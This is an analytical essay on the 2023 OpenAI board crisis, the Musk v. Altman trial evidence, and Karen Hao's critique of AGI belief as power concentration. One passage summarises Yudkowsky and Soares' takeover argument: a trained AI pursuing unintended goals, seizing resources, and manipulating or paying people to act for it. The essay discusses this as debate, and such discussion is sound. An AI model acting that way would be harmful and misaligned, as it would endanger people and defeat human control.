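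Much of this came from Murati, who supplied most or all of the screenshots and a story she had heard from Lightcap that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever didn't check the story with Lightcap. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it "didn't occur" to him. He admitted that he hadn't really known whether Altman supported or opposed the review of GPT-4 Turbo, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo clearly shows why Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but it is less reliable as evidence that Altman did everything Sutskever accused him of.

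Sutskever also said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which became possible only after several directors left. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which Murati told Altman that constant panic and changing priorities were causing chaos. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, so ChatGPT's success didn't start these conflicts, though it may have made them worse, as Hao and Warzel argued.

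Sutskever changed sides within days of the firing. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes him explaining that he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". Sutskever denied worrying about his shares, although a message from Lightcap implied that he held about $4 billion worth.

### The call with Anthropic

On 18 November, the day after announcing Altman's firing, OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety. Sutskever recalled a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic was excited about taking over OpenAI's leadership but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever had been very unhappy about the idea. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, but he didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made contact first.

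Toner disputed this account on social media, saying it was false that she had made the call happen, according to Marketing AI Institute. Her denial doesn't rule out an approach by another director, and TechCentral's *OpenAI board 'approached Anthropic CEO about merger'* (2023) had reported at the time that the board initiated the contact. Toner testified that the merger was "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI.

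These talks give some support to people who blame effective altruism for the firing, because the directors considered handing OpenAI to a company with close ties to the movement. But the directors had just lost their chief executive and were at risk of losing their staff, and Amodei was one of the few people with experience running a leading AI lab. He also knew OpenAI from the inside. Because the talks came after the firing, they are better evidence of what the directors were willing to do next than of why they had acted.

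### What the directors told the court

The trial of *Musk v. Altman* began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility. That strategy gave them little reason to ask about anyone's beliefs. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also cut Musk off when he kept warning that AI could kill everyone. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that she considered extinction outside the scope of the case. The trial was therefore bound to produce more evidence of distrust than of belief.

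Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that she described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight. Fortune (2024) had earlier quoted her saying much the same, that all four directors had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in the same live blog of the trial that Toner learned about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter.

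McCauley gave the most specific account. In a deposition that Heath quotes, she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision:

- Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, it had approved only one.
- He didn't tell the directors about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
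- He didn't tell them before OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- He claimed McCauley had said that Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He claimed OpenAI's lawyers had told him that GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a safety review.

A lawyer worded these accusations and McCauley mostly answered yes, so the list may be tidier than the directors' thinking was at the time. Four of the six concern safety, but three of those four are also accusations that Altman misled the board or failed to inform it. A director who never thought about human extinction could still object to a chief executive claiming an approval that was never given.

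The claim about Toner followed a paper she published in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner said Altman was furious and lied to other directors to get her removed. McCauley denied saying what Altman attributed to her. Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he also supported removing Toner.

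Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's complaint in her testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she called her concerns "completely management related", and she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. She thought that OpenAI was at risk of falling apart and that the board hadn't followed a trustworthy process. Toner was scathing about this change of direction, saying that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

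Altman denied being dishonest. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that when Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered, "I believe so". He acknowledged hearing people say that business associates had called him a liar. The directors didn't ask for his side of the story before firing him. Toner confirmed that they also hadn't heard from Brockman, looked at either man's personnel file or consulted Microsoft.

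On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors rejected Musk's claims after deliberating for about two hours. They found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it. The deadline was a threshold issue, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, so the jury did not consider the merits of the case. The court therefore didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, let alone whether Altman had lied to the board or deserved to be fired. Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported.

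### How much effective altruism explains

Distrust of Altman explains more of the evidence than a clash of beliefs about AI does. Sutskever and Murati complained about him in writing before the firing, when neither was testifying in a lawsuit. People with quite different views on AI also reached similar conclusions about him. Toner and McCauley have a reason to emphasize concerns about his honesty now, since doing so makes them look like responsible directors rather than zealots, but the older documents support their account.

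Beliefs about AGI still made that distrust more urgent. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi". This closely matches what Hao had reported Sutskever saying about the button. A board that thought it was supervising an ordinary software company might instead have reprimanded Altman or spent a few months investigating him.

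Effective altruism in particular explains less, because the four directors who voted to remove Altman don't look like members of one faction. Toner and McCauley had only two of the four votes they needed. D'Angelo had practical reasons to distrust Altman. According to Toner's deposition, Altman and Brockman had tried to remove him in April 2023 over a conflict of interest, because Quora's chatbot app used models from OpenAI's competitors. Toner thought they were looking for an excuse to get rid of a director who had started asking more questions. D'Angelo's questions had also led the board to discover that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund while serving as a supposedly independent director. Sutskever shared the movement's fear of AGI, but he had recently supported removing Toner, and he opposed the merger with Anthropic.

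The effective altruism movement did influence who was on the board. The directors had considered adding four AI safety experts, among them Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy when it funded OpenAI. Toner testified that Altman generally proposed people with startup experience instead and helped deadlock the search. This was a dispute about who should oversee AGI, much as Hao's factional account would predict. If two of Altman's candidates had held Toner's and McCauley's seats, the vote to fire him would probably have failed.

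The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that destroying OpenAI could be "consistent with the mission". Sutskever attributed the remark to Toner. By his account, executives had warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but thought it was definitely not true at the time.

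Toner was describing the board's job as OpenAI's founders had designed it, since it owed its duty to humanity and not to shareholders. A nonprofit that could never let its company fail would have had little power over it. Her remark can also easily sound like a doomer's, and she was certainly prepared to accept an enormous loss. She did not persuade most of the employees, who had a great deal to lose if she was right.

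### Who had a say

Hao's main conclusion in 2023, as she told Hendrix, was that whether Altman stayed or went, more than 99.99% of the world was watching from the sidelines with "zero say". She said three board members had been able to change the direction of AI development behind closed doors. Four directors had in fact signed, but her point stands. It didn't depend on knowing why the board had acted, and it also applies to the people who brought Altman back, mostly employees with shares and Microsoft, which had invested billions. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band" that created the technology.

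Nobody outside OpenAI had chosen the directors who fired Altman, and they didn't explain their decision to the public they were meant to serve. This weakens the argument that the nonprofit board was holding him to account on the public's behalf.

Hao wanted policymakers to hear from workers, civil society groups, small businesses and people afraid of losing their jobs. She thought policymakers relied too heavily on AI companies, particularly OpenAI. Someone in Washington had told her the week before that officials took it for granted that they would talk to the companies, and only then worked out who else to ask.

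## The argument that both camps share one faith, and the replies, 2025 to 2026

Hao's complaint about the board crisis, that a handful of people were deciding everyone's future, is also the conclusion of a more general argument. She made it in *Empire of AI* and in Democracy Now!'s *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025). It has four steps:

1. AGI has no scientific grounding. Scientists don't agree on what human intelligence is, so nobody can say what would count as recreating it, and there is no evidence that anyone can.
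2. Boomers and doomers both believe all the same that AGI is possible and near.
3. Each camp concludes that it must control the technology, because everything depends on who builds it.
4. The belief therefore serves to concentrate power, whichever camp holds it.

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao writes that the boomers and doomers were "preaching from the same bible". In her account, the doomers warned of fire and brimstone and the boomers promised heaven, but both claimed "a moral authority" to keep AI development in their followers' hands.

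Democracy Now! rebroadcast its interview with Hao in July 2026, but she recorded it in May 2025, so her remarks don't account for the following year's developments in AI. She repeated the argument in 2026, to The Intercept (2026) in January and in The Diary Of A CEO's two-hour podcast *AI Whistleblower* (2026) on 26 March.

### Religion and empire

Hao compares the AI industry's belief in AGI to the Christianity of European colonial powers. Bellan (2025), in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, explains that the colonial powers promised to save souls while they extracted resources, and that AI companies promise AGI will "benefit all humanity". A missionary could be sincere and still help an empire take land, and the comparison lets Hao make the same point about AI researchers without calling them liars. She told The Intercept that some people in the industry are political actors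 who use the AGI story to gain power, while others truly believe it.

She also draws four parallels between AI companies and empires. The companies take resources that aren't theirs, such as writers' work and people's photographs. They underpay workers, including people in Kenya who label data for a couple of dollars a day. They employ or fund most AI researchers, and so influence what the public learns about the technology. Finally, they claim a civilising mission against an evil empire, which for OpenAI was once Google and is now usually China.

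Only the last of these has much to do with faith. An oil company can take land, underpay workers and fund favorable research without believing in anything like AGI. The comparison with Christianity is also limited, because people can see whether AI companies' promises come true, which they could not do with the missionaries' promise of salvation in the next world.

Hao's best-known mistake concerns the first parallel. In November 2025, Andy Masley, who runs the group Effective Altruism DC, questioned her water figures, including her comparison of Google's planned data centre in Chile with local water use. She corrected the comparison that December after learning that a government document had mixed up litres and cubic metres. Her corrected text says that the centre could use more water than the town's population. She also changed "water consumption" to "water use" in a passage about AI's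 total footprint, since much of that water doesn't evaporate. The Intercept's interviewer mentioned Masley's effective altruism job when she described the pushback as coming mainly from supporters of AI, but Hao called his criticisms "very valid". The error weakened one example of what the companies take, but it doesn't affect the shared-faith argument, because none of that argument's four steps depends on how much water a data centre uses.

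### Ill-defined or impossible

Hao usually claims both that AGI has no agreed definition and that nobody has evidence it can be built. She is largely right about the definition. On The Diary Of A CEO, she said that Altman tells Congress AGI will cure cancer and tells consumers it will be a wonderful digital assistant, while OpenAI's deal with Microsoft defined it as a system that generates $100 billion of revenue. The first two are sales pitches about what AGI would do, and the third is a definition that has nothing to do with intelligence.

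Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, describes a survey in which some questions were about machines able to do most jobs as well as a typical person, and others were about the full automation of labour. The median answers to the two kinds of question differed by more than 69 years.

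But a vague word can still refer to something real. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen said he wasn't convinced that AGI was a well-defined concept, but he was "completely willing to accept" that very powerful AI exists, and thought of it as a continuum with no single threshold. If he is right, the companies may be wrong to talk about the day AGI arrives and still be right about the direction of the technology. Hao's claim that nobody knows what AGI means also makes it hard to support her claim that the evidence for it is missing. Once someone picks a definition, even Microsoft's, evidence can count for or against AGI.

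In January 2026 Hao told The Intercept that a 2025 survey had found that 75% of AI researchers "do not think that we're on the path to AGI". She probably meant the survey in AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding more computing power and data to current AI models was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

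That question is narrower than the one Hao described. A researcher who expected some new method to reach AGI within ten years could have given the same answer. The result better supports her separate view that the enormous build-out of data centres is technically unnecessary. The Decoder reports that 67% of the respondents came from academia, which helps her case because she thinks company money distorts what researchers say.

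Other surveys give her argument less support. In one from 2023, cited in the forecasting review, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2047. The review warns that such surveys may attract optimists and that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, but it would still be odd to call the median view of a field a fringe faith.

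Experts also disagree widely about particular milestones. The review cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each carrying a $1 million prize.

Hao said in March 2026 that AI systems are good at some things and poor at others because companies have to choose which skills to train. She also asked whether a calculator is intelligent because it does sums faster than a person. Mathematics fits her explanation quite well, since a computer can check the answers. But patchy progress is still evidence of a kind, and she had claimed in May 2025 that there was no evidence.

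### What the believers say

Hao points out that people who expect AGI call themselves believers and talk about an AI god, and that Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance long before she did. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a 2008 article on "apocalyptic AI" by Robert Geraci, who found visions of a robotic paradise in the work of the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In such stories, paradise follows upheaval, as in many Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world.

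The resemblance may explain why the idea attracts people and why they hold it so firmly, but it can't show that the idea is false. People judge a flood warning by evidence such as rainfall, even though the warning resembles the story of Noah.

Hao's better evidence is that believers often can't explain how their predictions would come about. She told Democracy Now! about a self-described boomer researcher who said that after AGI "everything becomes perfect". She asked how AGI would feed people who have no food now. He wasn't sure, but thought it might give the middle class more opportunities. When she pressed him, he said AGI would create trillions of dollars and "we can just give them cash payouts". She asked who "we" were, and which institutions would pay.

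He clearly hadn't thought about it, and his answer is a good reason not to leave the distribution of AI's benefits to people like him. But he is only one unnamed researcher, and Hao's question was about politics. Someone can have good reasons to expect a technology without knowing who will gain from it. Others in the industry had thought about payouts in more detail. Hao notes that Altman's foundation ran a controlled study of cash payments, and that OpenAI in its early years considered capping AI companies' windfall profits and distributing the excess as a basic income. Nothing came of either, which supports her suspicion better than the conversation does.

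In Hao's reconstruction, doomers think human intelligence is fully computational, so enough data and computing power will inevitably reproduce it. They also think people learn from one another slowly because they communicate badly, whereas digital minds could share everything perfectly and improve very fast. Since no inferior species has ever ruled a superior one, they conclude that AI would come to rule us and might get rid of us. Hao argues that this reasoning leaves questions unanswered, such as whether these beings would have bodies and how they would gain control of the physical world.

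On The Diary Of A CEO, Hao attributed the first premise to Sutskever and his mentor, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. She described a conference talk in which Sutskever showed a chart of animals' brain sizes against their intelligence. He took it to mean that a bigger digital brain would be more intelligent. Hao is right that this is a hypothesis and that other scientists reject it.

But many doomers don't rely on it. The best-known statement of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can choose exactly what goals a system will end up with. In their view, a system much better than people at planning would probably pursue goals that no one intended. It would kill people as a side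 effect of taking the resources it needed, and humanity wouldn't get a second try. This argument doesn't assume that the brain is a statistical engine or that machines communicate perfectly. They also answer the question about bodies, arguing that an AI on the internet could get people to act for it by paying, persuading or tricking them.

Their argument also has weak points. They may be wrong about how loosely training controls a system's goals, or about how much a planner could achieve against resistance. Researchers can debate and partly test these questions, but Hao's summary leaves them out.

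When the podcast's host, Steven Bartlett, asked why the mechanism mattered if AI could do people's work anyway, Hao answered "yes and no". She said it mattered because companies act on the hypothesis, building ever larger models and doing great harm to other people. She then asked why anyone should want to build machines that replace people. That objection is serious and would be more urgent if AGI were possible.

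Many people also fit neither camp. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. A person who says 10% is uncertain, which is nearly the opposite of the conviction Hao describes. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's AI subcultures, told Qureshi in June 2026 that the industry is fractured and its motives vary, from real optimism to a feeling that the technology is coming regardless. Another summary of the interview, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, reports her worry that some journalists mock people who take existential risk seriously. The interview appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers would welcome that criticism. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who does not share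 their sympathies, separates AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), so an interest in safety need not make anyone a doomer.

### Who wants to be in control

Hao has good evidence for the third step in the case of OpenAI's founders. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Hao told The Diary Of A CEO that Altman had previously worried about engineered viruses, and that his new language closely matched Musk's. She thinks he was writing for "an audience of one", because he wanted Musk to help him start OpenAI.

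Later the founders had to choose a chief executive for the company's planned for-profit arm. Brockman and Sutskever first preferred Musk. According to Hao's reporting, Altman then asked Brockman whether it would be dangerous to give someone so famous and unpredictable control of such a powerful technology. This persuaded Brockman, who then persuaded Sutskever. Altman got the job, so in this case fear of AGI did help decide who would control it.

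The pattern continued as people left OpenAI. Musk founded xAI, Amodei co-founded Anthropic, Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence and Murati started Thinking Machines Lab. Hao says each of them wanted to build AI "in their own image". Musk launched xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The departures also spread control from one company to several, though this does little for people outside those companies.

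Hao also says the companies need the threat of doom because it lets them argue that only they can be trusted. She told Bartlett that people should treat Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe as an attempt to persuade them to give up power and resources, not as "a genuine prediction". Yet she thinks he would sincerely say he believes it. She compared AI executives to Paul Atreides in the novel *Dune*, who knowingly takes on the role of the messiah in a planted myth and gradually loses track of whether the myth is true.

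Hao's explanation is psychologically believable, but it makes her claim very hard to test, because nothing Amodei says could count against it. If he is insincere, Hao can say he is manipulating the public, and if he is sincere, she can say he has lost himself in the myth. The actions he and others ask governments to take are better evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an international treaty that would stop everyone from building superintelligence, including companies that promise to do it safely. They want governments to monitor large collections of advanced chips. According to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), an interview with Soares from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, more than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter. Most of them, unlike Musk and a few others, had no AI company to put in charge. People who say nobody should build a technology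 are not asking to own it, so Hao's third step fails for them. She could reply that the treaty would give governments a great deal of power over computing, which is true, but her complaint is about private companies that nobody elected.

The slowdown calls of September 2026 are harder to interpret. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, reports that Altman, Amodei and Musk all urged slower development within about a week. A slowdown could benefit them by preserving their lead. But Lennard also mentions that AI shares had fallen amid the warnings, which is strange if the three meant to attract investors. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that Amodei repeated his call at a conference where the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia argued for going as fast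 as possible. Nvidia sells to every company in the race, so it doesn't need to argue that any one of them should win. Amodei's support for outside evaluators at least limits his own company, although it doesn't give the public a vote.

Hao's fourth step doesn't depend on the third. Bartlett asked her whether some of these executives had a stronger moral compass than others, and she said it didn't matter, because replacing all of them with better people would still leave a few companies making decisions for billions who have no say. Bartlett objected that people can vote for politicians who will regulate AI. Hao answered that the industry was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the midterm elections to block such laws. This argument is more convincing than the one about faith, and it would apply equally to executives who believed only in profit.

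Belief still affects how the companies use their power. Hao told Democracy Now! that when Altman testified to the Senate during the Biden administration, he welcomed regulation but directed senators away from jobs, copyright and the environment and towards future rogue systems. At a 2025 hearing he asked for light regulation so that America could beat China. Both the fear of AI in the first hearing and its promise in the second served him, and in her account neither left much room for rules on what his company was already selling.

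### Other critics with the same target

Before Hao, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres had grouped these beliefs together in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which gave a single name to seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the pursuit of AGI through these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics. Their engineering argument is easier to assess. They say nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do. Hao cites Google's firing of Gebru, after she co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, as an example of a company suppressing inconvenient research.

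Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) also criticizes space colonies and billionaires' other plans for the far future. The title of a review by the political scientist Henry Farrell, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), roughly sums up the charge. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the argument closest to Hao's. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) quotes their earlier book *The AI Con*, which calls doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". In their view, both groups think that AI is inevitable, autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well "if we play our cards right". The last part doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that building superhuman AI will end in disaster no matter who does it.

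By late 2026 versions of the argument were common. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes tech "prophets" who say that only they can keep humanity safe from their creations, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story imposed by the AI industry. Lennard finds "theological overtones" in the choice between destruction and salvation, but she doesn't much care what the executives believe. She argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms while opposition to data centres was growing across party lines. Her claim is about attention, so it could be true even if the risk of extinction is real.

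Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, asks who benefits from the stories told about AI. He recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted to inventing the term "artificial intelligence" while "trying to get money for a summer study in 1956". In September 2026 Donald Trump told the United Nations that America would officially call AI "super intelligence", and presented it as a source of national power. Merchant thinks the extinction story was winning out over Trump's and leaving Anthropic and OpenAI in a position to profit. But companies can profit from a true warning, so knowing who benefits doesn't settle whether to believe it.

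Hao's contribution to this argument is mostly reporting. Gebru and Torres worked largely from what the believers had published, while Hao used her interviews with OpenAI's staff to show how the belief influenced particular decisions, such as the choice between Musk and Altman. She also reported on the consequences in Kenya and Chile, which few writers on AGI's philosophy have done.

She also offers an alternative. Her favourite example is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand that wanted to transcribe its archive for people learning the language. It asked the community whether they wanted an AI tool, collected a couple of hundred hours of recordings from volunteers within days, and built a speech recogniser that worked. Hao compares such systems to bicycles and the companies' models to rockets, and says society could have AI's benefits by building bicycles. She has a good case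 for speech recognition and protein structure prediction, another of her examples. It is much less clear whether a collection of small tools could also replace a general assistant.
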